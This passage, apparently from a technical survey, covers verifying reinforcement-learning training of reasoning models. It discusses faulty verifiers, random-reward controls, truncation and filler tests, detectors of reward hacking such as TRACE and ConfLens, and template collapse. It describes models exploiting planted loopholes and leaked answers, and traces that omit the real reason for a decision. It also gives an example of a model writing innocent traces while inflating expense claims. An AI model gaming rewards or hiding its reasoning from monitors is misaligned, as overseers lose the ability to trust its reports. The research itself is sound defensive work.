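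The explanations got worse, but that doesn't show that the judges were choosing responses by their style. The outcome-trained 14-billion-parameter judge still scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, which was designed partly to expose style bias. It may have weighed the evidence without writing it down. To test whether the judge relies on style, a trainer could give it pairs in which the more detailed response is the wrong one, and compare its choices with those of the starting model.

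### A verifier that checks only the last pair

All the rewards in the option-A experiment were correct. If a verifier instead accepts some wrong answers, the model can lose the skill entirely while its reward rises. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave Qwen2-0.5B the task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, such as 21 21 12 12 21 21, so a model could earn full reward by copying the hint.

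The experiment used 20 rounds of GRPO, a total of only 320 responses, with five seeds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 69.5% of responses before training and 99.4% after. The share of fully correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Correctness is the acceptance rate *p* times 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. It falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

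where the dots mean rates of change. At the start, *p* was about 0.70 and *q* about 0.56. One extra point of acceptance then adds 0.44 points of correctness, and one extra point of *q* removes 0.70. Correctness therefore falls if *q* rises by more than about 0.63 points for each point of acceptance. The verifier gives both kinds of accepted response the same reward, so nothing in the reward opposes such a shift.

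An imitation stage before GRPO had taught the model to solve the problem, to copy the hint and to give answers that the verifier would reject, so the experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can amplify a fault that is already common. In a simpler simulated problem, correctness fell from the outset when half of the accepted responses were initially wrong, but rose with reward when only a tenth were. Moya and colleagues scored only the final line, so their results don't show whether the intermediate replacements stayed correct.

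The researchers prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and rewards would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Someone who knows the task may still see in the logs that an answer copies the hint, but more statistics from the same verifier can't replace an independent check. Checking a small number of responses can be enough. When the researchers added a correction based on full checks of a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, the model ended at 95.2% correct.

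### Random rewards as a control

A trainer can also assign rewards at random, regardless of correctness. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the verifier accounts for little of the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the more recent AIME 2025.

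One explanation is that training amplified a habit of reasoning in the style of code, which worked well for this model. GRPO's cap on probability changes is relative, so with a cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Even training on a random reward could therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random, format-only and wrong rewards make Qwen2.5-Math retrieve memorized answers.

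Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the account based on the cap. In their runs, the cap affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This size comparison is weaker evidence than their experiment, because with random rewards the rest of the update is noise that averages out, whereas a small push in a constant direction can add up over many steps. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with the cap removed and sometimes got worse with it in place.

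They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain. But their formula for the damage doesn't explain why a model would improve. In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, a true reward gives the correct ones a combined lead of 3 over the group average. With 8 correct, the lead is 4. A random reward reduces both leads to zero on average, so the stronger model loses less only because it had less to learn. The Llama result also doesn't rule out memorized test problems, because the researchers report signs of contamination in both the model's base and its teacher.

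*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards and got different results. Because the responses were identical, their quality can't be the whole explanation. The starting model matters, but it is not yet clear why. The idea that reward amplifies code-style reasoning is one of several hypotheses.

The random-reward control is useful even without an explanation for its result. A short run with random rewards takes about as much compute as any run of the same length, and a trainer can test the resulting model on problems published after the starting model. A run that rewards only format is also worth adding because its effect is hard to predict. In the small GSM8K testbed, it eliminated most of the model's accuracy.

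## Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A trace can be readable, correct and relevant to the question without affecting the answer that follows it. To find out whether the answer depends on the trace, a trainer has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. A program that checks each step answers a related question, whether the trace is a valid derivation. The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

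| Test | Answer changes, or check fails | Answer stays, or check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and force an answer | The model needed the missing part | The answer was already available, from the trace, the question or a shortcut |
| Insert an error | The model uses that step | The model ignores the step or corrects the error |
| Replace the trace with filler of equal length | The content of the trace matters | The model can answer without it |
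| Check every step with a program | The trace isn't a valid derivation, though it may have helped | The derivation is valid, though the model may not have used it |

### Cutting the trace

For the first test, the trainer cuts a finished trace at some point, adds the closing tag and the opening of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. If the model still answers 105 to the pencil question when the whole trace is removed, it didn't need a trace for that question.

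On hard problems, a model forced to answer from part of its reasoning trace is usually right only if that part already contains the answer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024. The model scored 13%, 33% and 60% with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the trace. The kept part already contained the answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems.

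Many traces continue long after that point. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three models, all with at least 14 billion parameters. They excluded questions that the models could answer without a trace. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, and the text after it hardly changed the answer. Depending on the test, Gemma-4-26B reached this sentence after an average of 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. An early answer is therefore common in honest reasoning too.

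### A hacking score from truncated traces

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use forced answers to detect shortcuts. Their score, TRACE, is the area under a curve of expected reward against the fraction of the trace kept:

$$\text{score}=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(f)\bigr]\,df$$

Here *R*(*f*) is the reward for an answer forced after a fraction *f* of the trace. On mathematics questions, the method samples five answers at each cut and averages their rewards. A model scores 0.2 if it gets no reward before 80% of its trace and full reward after that, and 1 if it exploits a leaked answer from the start. The method measures reward instead of agreement with the final answer because, with some shortcuts, many different answers get the reward. A response counts as hacked if it scores above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

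The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with a relative of GRPO and planted four loopholes:

- In mathematics, the correct answer stood before the question, disguised as a problem number.
- The mathematics verifier accepted any negative number.
- The coding prompt included the solution and told the model to admit any use of it.
- The coding verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

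The TRACE paper counts a response as hacked if it earned reward only through the loophole, and tests this by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one or repairing the verifier. It compares TRACE with a larger model that read the reasoning traces, using F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that were hacks. For Qwen2.5-3B with a leaked answer, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE held at about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

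Many of these traces contained little for the monitor to detect, because a model using the negative-number loophole could solve the problem properly and add a minus sign at the end. Forced answers revealed the loophole because they were negative even at the earliest truncation point.

Wang and colleagues also grouped responses by score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the leaked problem number. But they had already told the model in its instructions that hacked cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects. The score also can't be computed without a reasoning trace to truncate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing a trace under the faulty coding verifier, though a parser would have detected that the trace was missing.

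### Detecting early commitment to an answer

Sampling several answers at every cut is slow and requires a verifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both costs by measuring how certain the model is about the first token of a forced answer:

$$C=\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens *v*, and *p* is the model's probability for each. If four tokens are equally likely, *C* is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, *C* is −0.17. The detector, ConfLens, computes *C* after each reasoning step and takes the area under that curve. A large area means the model settled on an answer early.

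They tested models of 3 and 4 billion parameters with three kinds of shortcut. One was an open hint that attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. The others were a hidden hint in the prompt and a biased verifier, which in mathematics accepted any multiple of five. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the monitor:

| Task and shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
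| Mathematics, open hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, biased verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Coding, open hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Coding, hidden hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Coding, biased verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

ConfLens took about 0.2 to 0.35 seconds per question for this model, compared with nearly 4 for TRACE. It is more accurate than TRACE mostly on coding. The scores of 0.63 are poor, since flagging every response would give 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts.

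Both detectors used decision thresholds chosen on labelled examples, which a trainer facing an unknown shortcut won't have. The first token can also make the model look certain before it has chosen an answer, if every plausible answer starts with the same digit. Asking the model whether its answer would pass worked worse, because the model often reported less confidence when using a shortcut.

### Honest padding or an immediate shortcut

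Suppose one model reasons honestly, reaches the right answer after 300 tokens and then pads for 3,000 more. Another writes 3,300 tokens of plausible reasoning but uses a leaked answer that it could give from the first token. The honest trace scores 3,000/3,300, or 0.91, and the shortcut scores 1. If the cuts start at 10% of the trace, the first one falls at 330 tokens, so both models earn full reward at every cut.

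Taking the threshold from the starting model doesn't help. If that model also found the answer after 300 tokens but stopped at 400, its score was 0.25, so training that only added padding would raise the score and look like hacking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing the trained and starting models on questions without loopholes, but leave the test to future work. ConfLens has the same weakness, because the honest model's confidence is also high for most of its trace.

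To distinguish a model that reasons and then pads from one that doesn't need its reasoning, the trainer can force answers after 0, 50, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Reward should be plotted against the number of tokens, not the percentage of the reasoning. The first model earns little reward until about 300 tokens, however much it pads afterwards, while the second earns full reward at 0 tokens.

Success at zero tokens still doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The question may be easy, or the model may have memorized it. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found that models forced to skip their reasoning were much more likely to be right on questions they had seen in training than on new ones. The trainer therefore needs versions of the question without the shortcut. In the simplest cases, the forced answers should look like this:

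| What the model does | No trace | 300 tokens | No trace, wrong answer leaked | No trace, no leak, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then pads | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Copies the leaked answer | Right | Right | Copies the wrong answer | Wrong |
| Solves an easy question directly | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls a memorized answer | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

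Real models will produce mixtures of these patterns, so the trainer should sample several answers per cut and average over many questions. A model that guesses among four options still gets at least three of five samples right about 10% of the time.

The comparison also detects a model that can solve the problem but uses the shortcut instead. Removing the leak may not lower its accuracy with a full trace, but it will lower its accuracy with no trace. If the verifier is faulty, the equivalent step is to score the same forced answers with a repaired verifier.

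These tests are safer to use as measurements than as rewards. *CRoS* found that models rewarded for changing their answers when their reasoning was truncated wrote shorter, less informative traces.

### Inserting an error

Truncation shows when an answer becomes available, and an inserted error can show which step the answer depends on. In the pencil problem, the trainer could change "15 cents per pencil" to "16 cents", remove everything after it and force an answer. An answer of 112 means the model used the altered price. If the answer is still 105, the model either ignored the step or worked out the price again. Letting the model keep writing instead of forcing an answer may show which it did, because an explicit correction would appear in the text.

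Scalena and colleagues used this test to check their finding about late text. They changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its original answer 61% of the time when they changed numbers up to and including the sentence where it settled on that answer, and removed the later text. It kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed only numbers after that sentence. Part of this gap may come from altering the stated answer itself, rather than the calculation behind it.

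*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a model can appear to depend on late reasoning steps when it mostly depends on a final line stating the answer. Qwen2.5-3B read worked GSM8K solutions with errors in the last third of the steps. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with an answer line, but by only 4 when Garcia removed it.

Another test gave models solutions in which every step was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion one. A careless error test is therefore most misleading for small models. The models didn't write these solutions, so the result doesn't show that they ignore their own working while writing it.

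Garcia recommends that, before drawing conclusions from inserted errors, the trainer measure accuracy from the question alone, record where the answer appears in the trace, and insert errors at every position instead of only one.

### Replacing the trace with filler

Deleting a trace removes its content and shortens the text that the model processes before answering. Replacing the trace with filler of equal length, such as repeated dots, removes only the content. If accuracy drops with deletion but not with filler, the model benefits from the extra tokens and not from their content. If accuracy drops with both, the content matters to the answer.

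He et al. ran this test on distilled models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and on Qwen3-32B. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the models' MATH-500 accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Three other replacements that didn't use the original content gave accuracies within 11 points of those with filler, so the drop doesn't seem to depend on a particular kind of filler. The same pattern appeared in 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained using GRPO with either correct or random rewards.

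The paper also explains why filler can't replace some kinds of reasoning. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete in one pass. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. Filler adds room for parallel work but carries no intermediate results.

To test this, the researchers trained small models to combine long sequences of operations in which order matters and there are 60 possible results. After outcome-only reinforcement learning on sequences of 32 operations, the models scored 71% to 80% with their own traces and 1.4% to 1.9% when those traces were replaced. Guessing would score 1.7%. The theorem describes what happens as problems get longer, so it doesn't establish whether a particular MATH question requires a trace.

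The trainer should also include a version with neither trace nor filler, because filler itself can change accuracy. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that filler raised some large models' accuracy by up to 13 points, but that certain word lists used as filler cut another model's accuracy to nearly zero. They found no lasting benefit from filler after reinforcement learning.

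### Checking every step with a program

A trace can affect the answer and still be wrong. To measure this without a judge model, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of grade-school problems that records which quantities each step needs. Their program checks that:

1. the trace defines every quantity before using it;
2. each step uses the right inputs;
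3. the arithmetic is correct;
4. the last step defines the quantity that the question asks for.

The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model to imitate valid traces with up to 15 operations. They used no reinforcement learning, so the result shows how traces can fail even without reward pressure. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, the hardest level. At that level, the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers failed in these ways:

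| Error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The program can't parse the trace | 352 |
| A step uses the wrong quantity, but the value is the same | 234 |
| A wrong value disappears when multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reaches the answer, which is right by coincidence | 20 |
| A quantity is undefined, out of order or redefined | 14 |
| A quantity isn't in the problem, or another input is wrong | 7 |
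| A wrong value is never used again | 4 |

None of these traces failed the arithmetic check, so a monitor that verifies equations would miss them. About half passed every check that uses only the trace, and their faults showed only when the traces were compared with the problem.

The 31.6% shouldn't be applied to ordinary word problems. All iGSM arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, which makes matching values and zeros much more common. The program could identify a wrong value in only 143 of the traces, or 6% of the correct answers. The program also doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies, so it passed 109 traces that led to wrong answers.

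Exact checking is still a useful complement to the judge-based estimates of 50% to 69% mentioned earlier, because it doesn't depend on how strict a judge is. A trainer could add some generated problems to the evaluation and ask the model to write each step as an equation with named quantities. Some of these problems should be longer than the training problems, because the gap between right answers and valid traces was largest on the longer ones.

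### Phrases that persist without helping

Some text in a trace may have no effect on the answer. One explanation, known as vestigial reasoning, is that training reinforces phrases that accompany reward, whether or not they contributed to it.

Suppose a model decides loan applications and earns reward for approving anyone with a negative net income. Traces that discuss income usually lead it to approve people with high incomes, which earns nothing. Traces that discuss something else earn more reward, so training reinforces them, and the model learns to apply the rule without writing it down. The trace then omits the real reason for the decision rather than encoding it. In an experiment with loan decisions, a trained model gave mostly the same answers when it had to respond without a trace.

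In online discussion of this account, one critic argued that training on outcomes alone would mostly remove useless text. The critic attributed the examples to unfamiliar inputs or to rewards that also scored the trace. One supporting example did use such a reward. A model earned reward for larger expense claims and lost reward for writing that it planned to lie. It wrote innocent traces and kept inflating its claims even after the experimenter deleted those traces.

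The objection is probably too strong for GRPO. Removing a phrase that doesn't affect correctness doesn't increase the reward, and although the loss slightly favors shorter correct responses, that effect disappears once every response in a group is right. The account is most plausible for simple decisions like the ones about these loans. It can't explain whole traces on problems where filler makes accuracy collapse.

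Participants also disagreed about length penalties. Some thought a penalty should remove useless phrases but might encourage the model to pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable words. Others replied that long traces leave more room for hidden messages. Neither side had tested its claim.

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result in models with reasoning traces turned off. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained to find the smallest set of facts that explains an access decision, and an exact program scored its answers. In one run, reinforcement learning barely changed accuracy, from 53% to 56%, but the model stopped testing altered requests and spent all 30 turns checking candidate explanations. So a model's procedure can change without improving its answers much. The reward penalized testing requests but not checking explanations,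 so this change isn't clear evidence of a vestigial habit.

### Odd text can still be useful

Text that looks like nonsense may still contribute to the answer. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of large models' traces considerably reduced performance. Part of that drop may have come from disrupting the surrounding text. Removing the same amount of readable text at similar positions would help separate the effect of this disruption from the effect of losing the illegible text itself.

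Puduppully and colleagues' experiments with damaged traces give mixed evidence on whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Models trained to write traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of questions in the training range correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained to write no trace. The models kept writing the unrelated traces because they had learned to by imitation, even though the traces did not help them answer.

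Other models were trained on traces in which the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled. None of their traces passed the checker, yet the models solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% without a trace. Some of the benefit probably came from the readable sentences that followed. When the whole trace was scrambled, accuracy in the training range fell to 67%, below the 88% without a trace. The experiment shows that a partly unreadable trace can help, but it doesn't show that the scrambled part contributes.

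A trainer can test whether the answer depends on an odd phrase by removing the phrase before the trace is finished and letting the model continue from there. Deleting it from a finished trace is too weak a test, because the model can often copy the answer from a later sentence. He and colleagues found that shuffling all the sentences in finished traces changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the trace did.

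## Detecting reasoning that ignores the question

A reasoning trace that would fit any question can't contain the working for a particular one. If the answers are still right, the model must be getting them directly from the question, and an outcome-only reward stays steady. Entropy can stay steady too, because training code normally measures how much the output varies across repeated answers to the same question, not across different questions. A model with ten ways of writing "I identify the given quantities, choose the right operation and verify the result" has the same entropy on a question about pencils as on one about train timetables.

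Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They studied it mainly in agents, models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. *GTR* (2025) had already described a similar "thought collapse" in image-reading agents of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those agents earned reward only for their final actions, and longer training didn't help.

### Two kinds of variety

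Let *X* be the question and *Z* the trace. The total variety of traces splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of traces across all questions, and *H*(*Z*|*X*) is the entropy that remains once the question is fixed. The difference is the mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*), which measures how much a reader can learn about the question from the trace alone.

Suppose there are four equally common questions, and the model has two equally likely traces for each. If all eight traces are different, the total entropy of the traces is 3 bits, of which 1 bit is variety within a question and 2 bits are mutual information between question and trace. If training then leaves the model with the same two traces for all four questions, the total drops to 1 bit and the mutual information to zero. The variety within a question is still 1 bit, so a log of within-question entropy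 shows no change.

Wang and colleagues use the two parts to separate four regimes:

| Variety within a question | Trace depends on the question | Trace ignores the question |
|---|---|---|
| High | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Low | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The cybersecurity model that wrote "No" as its reasoning for every prompt had collapsed to low entropy, which is visible in an entropy log. Compressed reasoning can be harmless, because a model may have settled on one good method for each question.

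In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models on single-answer problems with five versions of GRPO and related methods. Accuracy eventually fell abruptly under all of them, including the two that penalized moving away from a reference model. The researchers attribute the drop to the models losing alternative strategies for the same question. A model with only one strategy per question can still write traces specific to that question, so a trainer should log both how varied the strategies are for each question and how specific the traces are to it.

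### Scoring every trace under every question

The detector takes *P* questions with *G* traces each and asks how probable each trace would have been after every question in the batch:

1. For each trace, compute the log-probability that the model gives it after its own question.
2. Do the same after each of the other *P* − 1 questions.
3. Count how often the trace's own question gives the highest score. This share is the retrieval accuracy.
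4. Compare the score under the trace's own question with the score under the average of all the questions.

If traces ignore the question, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/*P*, or 12.5% for eight questions and 1.6% for 64. The comparison in step 4 is the matched-minus-marginal estimate. For a trace of *T* tokens from question *i*, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[L_i-\ln\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}e^{L_j}\right)\right]$$

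where *L_j* is the trace's log-probability after question *j*. The detector averages this over all traces.

Take three questions and two traces of 50 tokens, both written for the first question:

| Trace | First question | Second question | Third question | Estimate per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to its question | −100 | −140 | −150 | 0.022 |
| Template | −100 | −101 | −100 | 0.005 |

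For the specific trace, the second and third probabilities are negligible, so the average probability is a third of the matched one. Its logarithm is −100 − ln 3, or −101.10, which is 1.10 below the matched value, and 1.10/50 is 0.022. For the template, the logarithm of the average is −100.24, which is only 0.24 below the matched value, and 0.24/50 is 0.005. Retrieval succeeds for the specific trace. The template produces a tie, so its result depends on how the code breaks ties.

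*MITS* (2025) uses the unaveraged value for a single trace, the log of *p*(trace | question)/*p*(trace), to choose between reasoning paths. A trainer can also use it to find the traces most worth reading, which have the lowest values.

Wang and colleagues write that the detector needs no extra inference pass, but that can't be right for step 2. With their default of eight questions and 16 traces per question, step 2 needs 1,024 scores, and sampling supplies only 128. To get the rest, the model has to process each trace again after each of the other seven questions. This takes much less compute than generating text, and scoring a small fixed set of questions every 50 training steps or so keeps the added compute low.

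### Why longer traces lower the estimate

The average over the *P* questions includes the trace's own question, so it is at least 1/*P* of the matched probability. The estimate is therefore at most ln *P* for the whole trace, or ln *P*/*T* per token. The specific trace above reaches this per-token ceiling of 0.022.

A 500-token trace that is just as specific to its question can score at most 0.0022, less than half the score of the 50-token template. If a run's traces grew tenfold, the estimate could therefore fall by 90% even if the traces depended on the question as much as before.

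The error would have gone in the opposite direction in *RAGEN-2*, where reasoning became shorter in all eight of the training runs plotted. None of those runs was on mathematics, where traces often lengthen and the per-token estimate would raise false alarms. One of the paper's versions divides the estimate by its spread across the batch, but it still starts from the per-token difference. When length is changing, retrieval accuracy and the per-sequence estimate, which is not divided by *T*, are better choices. Both can rise as traces lengthen, because each extra detail from the question makes it easier to identify which question a trace came from, so it helps to plot length alongside them.

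The ceiling of ln *P* remains even without the division. With eight questions it is only 2.1, and a trace can reach it by naming one object from the question. "For the pencils, I identify the given quantities, choose the right operation and verify the result" would pass easily if the other seven questions were about trains and gardens. Researchers used this kind of estimate for other purposes before *RAGEN-2* applied it to reasoning traces. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives it with the same average over a batch, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that it is loose once the true value exceeds the logarithm of the number of items compared.

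A harder test uses questions that differ only in their numbers. The trainer could delete any sentence in the pencil trace that restates the question, then score the trace against versions in which three pencils cost 45, 60 and 75 cents. A trace that computes 15 cents per pencil fits only the 45-cent version, while the template fits all three.

### How well the detector predicts performance

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on several tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Without question filtering, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings for the KL penalty, the entropy bonus (a term that rewards varied output) and question filtering, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

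A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and some of it may come from filtering, which often raised both mutual information and success. Several Sokoban runs also break the pattern:

| Questions kept in training | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy at that point | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Those with most of the reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest variance | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 |
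| Selected by response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 |

The most successful of these four runs had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the least successful had the highest. Retrieval accuracy is a poor basis for ranking finished models, though a fall in it during a run is a good reason to read traces.

Entropy can show that something has changed, so the claim that it misses the problem is too strong. In the main example, entropy spiked as retrieval accuracy fell, but the spike alone couldn't show whether the model was exploring or had stopped using the question. Format checks are less useful, because some runs had almost perfect formatting but low mutual information.

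### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to questions on which all responses earn similar rewards. The advantages are then small, and so is the task gradient, the part of the update that comes from the reward. Without division by the standard deviation, its size obeys

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

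where *R* is the reward for question *x* and *s* is the gradient of a response's log-probability. With a reward of 1 or 0, the first factor is 0.5 if the model succeeds half the time, 0.22 if it succeeds 5% of the time and zero if it never succeeds. The KL and entropy terms don't depend on reward, so they keep acting at full strength. Because they treat every question alike, the researchers argue, they gradually erase the differences between traces for different questions. They call this a signal-to-noise problem, with the reward differences as the signal.

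To check this, they sorted questions into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with each step up in variance, while the combined KL and entropy gradient stayed flat. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest group, where the task gradient nearly vanishes according to the text but remains substantial according to the figure's caption. PPO could produce a substantial gradient there, since its value network can assign nonzero advantages even when all rewards are equal.

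They also trained four Sokoban models, each updated on only a quarter of the questions at every step:

| Reward variance of the questions used | Success rate | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is good evidence that training on questions with little reward variance weakens the link between the question and the reasoning trace. It is much weaker evidence that the KL and entropy terms are responsible, because the experiment didn't vary them and the measurements cover the gradients' size but not their direction.

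The KL penalty is unlikely to have caused the drop in mutual information. It pulls the model toward a reference whose traces presumably did depend on the question, and the paper proves that a model close enough to its reference has nearly the same mutual information. An entropy bonus could lower mutual information if it raised variety within each question more than total variety. In the four-question example, raising within-question variety from 1 bit to 2 and total variety from 3 bits to 3.5 would cut mutual information from 2 bits to 1.5. But in the paper's training curves, mutual information stayed stable in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy, while it fell in the baseline. Repeating the lowest-quarter run with both coefficients at zero would directly test whether these terms contribute to the drop.

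### Keeping only questions with varied rewards

As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* ranks the questions in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. This often keeps far fewer than 90% of the questions. In one Sokoban run, it kept an average of 3.2 out of 8.

Suppose a batch has eight questions with eight responses each. The model gets half the responses right on four questions, one response right on another and none right on the other three. The variances are 0.25 for each of the first four questions, 0.11 for the fifth and zero for the rest, so the first four account for just over 90% of the total. The filter drops the fifth question along with the three that had no correct responses, although a small model may need to learn from such rare successes.

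The table shows the best success rate during PPO training without the filter, and the brackets show how filtering changed it. FrozenLake is a navigation task with slippery ground, and MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics problems.

| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3.3 (+22.9) | 17.0 (+6.2) | 12.9 (+16.0) | 42.4 (+4.9) |
| FrozenLake | 19.5 (0.0) | 36.5 (+1.6) | 67.0 (+10.9) | 85.0 (−0.6) |
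| MetaMathQA | 10.0 (−0.2) | 80.3 (+7.0) | 92.6 (+0.6) | 84.0 (+11.7) |
| Countdown | 23.0 (−0.7) | 56.6 (+1.6) | 97.9 (0.0) | 97.7 (+0.3) |

The filter raises average scores by 4 to 7 points at every model size, with no clear trend. Gains vary more by task, averaging 12.5 points on Sokoban, 4.8 on MetaMathQA, 3.0 on FrozenLake and 0.3 on Countdown. The smallest model's average gain comes entirely from Sokoban. The 7-billion-parameter model's large gain on MetaMathQA may partly reflect a poor baseline run, since that model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one without the filter.

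Some of the Sokoban gain may also come from compensating for too few questions. With 16 responses to each of eight questions, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%. An unfiltered PPO run with the same total of 128 responses, one for each of 128 questions, also reached 23.6%. GRPO needs several responses per question, but it can use more questions with fewer responses each. With four responses to each of 32 questions, success was 24.2% without the filter and 27.4% with it. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer responses entered the update.

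Filtering questions by variance can hurt when all questions have similar variance, because it discards useful data. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake run with GRPO where filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Three settings are too few to set a threshold.

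### What carries over to single-answer training

Countdown is the paper's clearest single-answer mathematics task, because the paper describes MetaMathQA as single-turn in one place and as allowing retries in another. With the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best scores under GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO by 1.2 to 2.8 points on MetaMathQA and 1.4 to 2.2 on Countdown. With 512 test questions and accuracies in this range, sampling error alone is about one to two points for the difference between two scores. All six changes are positive, so filtering probably helps a little, but far less than it does on Sokoban.

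The theory also changes under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the variance factor in the bound. The task gradient then disappears only when all rewards are equal, rather than fading steadily as they become more alike. The paper warns that this division amplifies noise when variance is low, but its bound on that noise concerns randomness in the reward itself. That bound is zero for a rule-based verifier, which always gives the same response the same reward.

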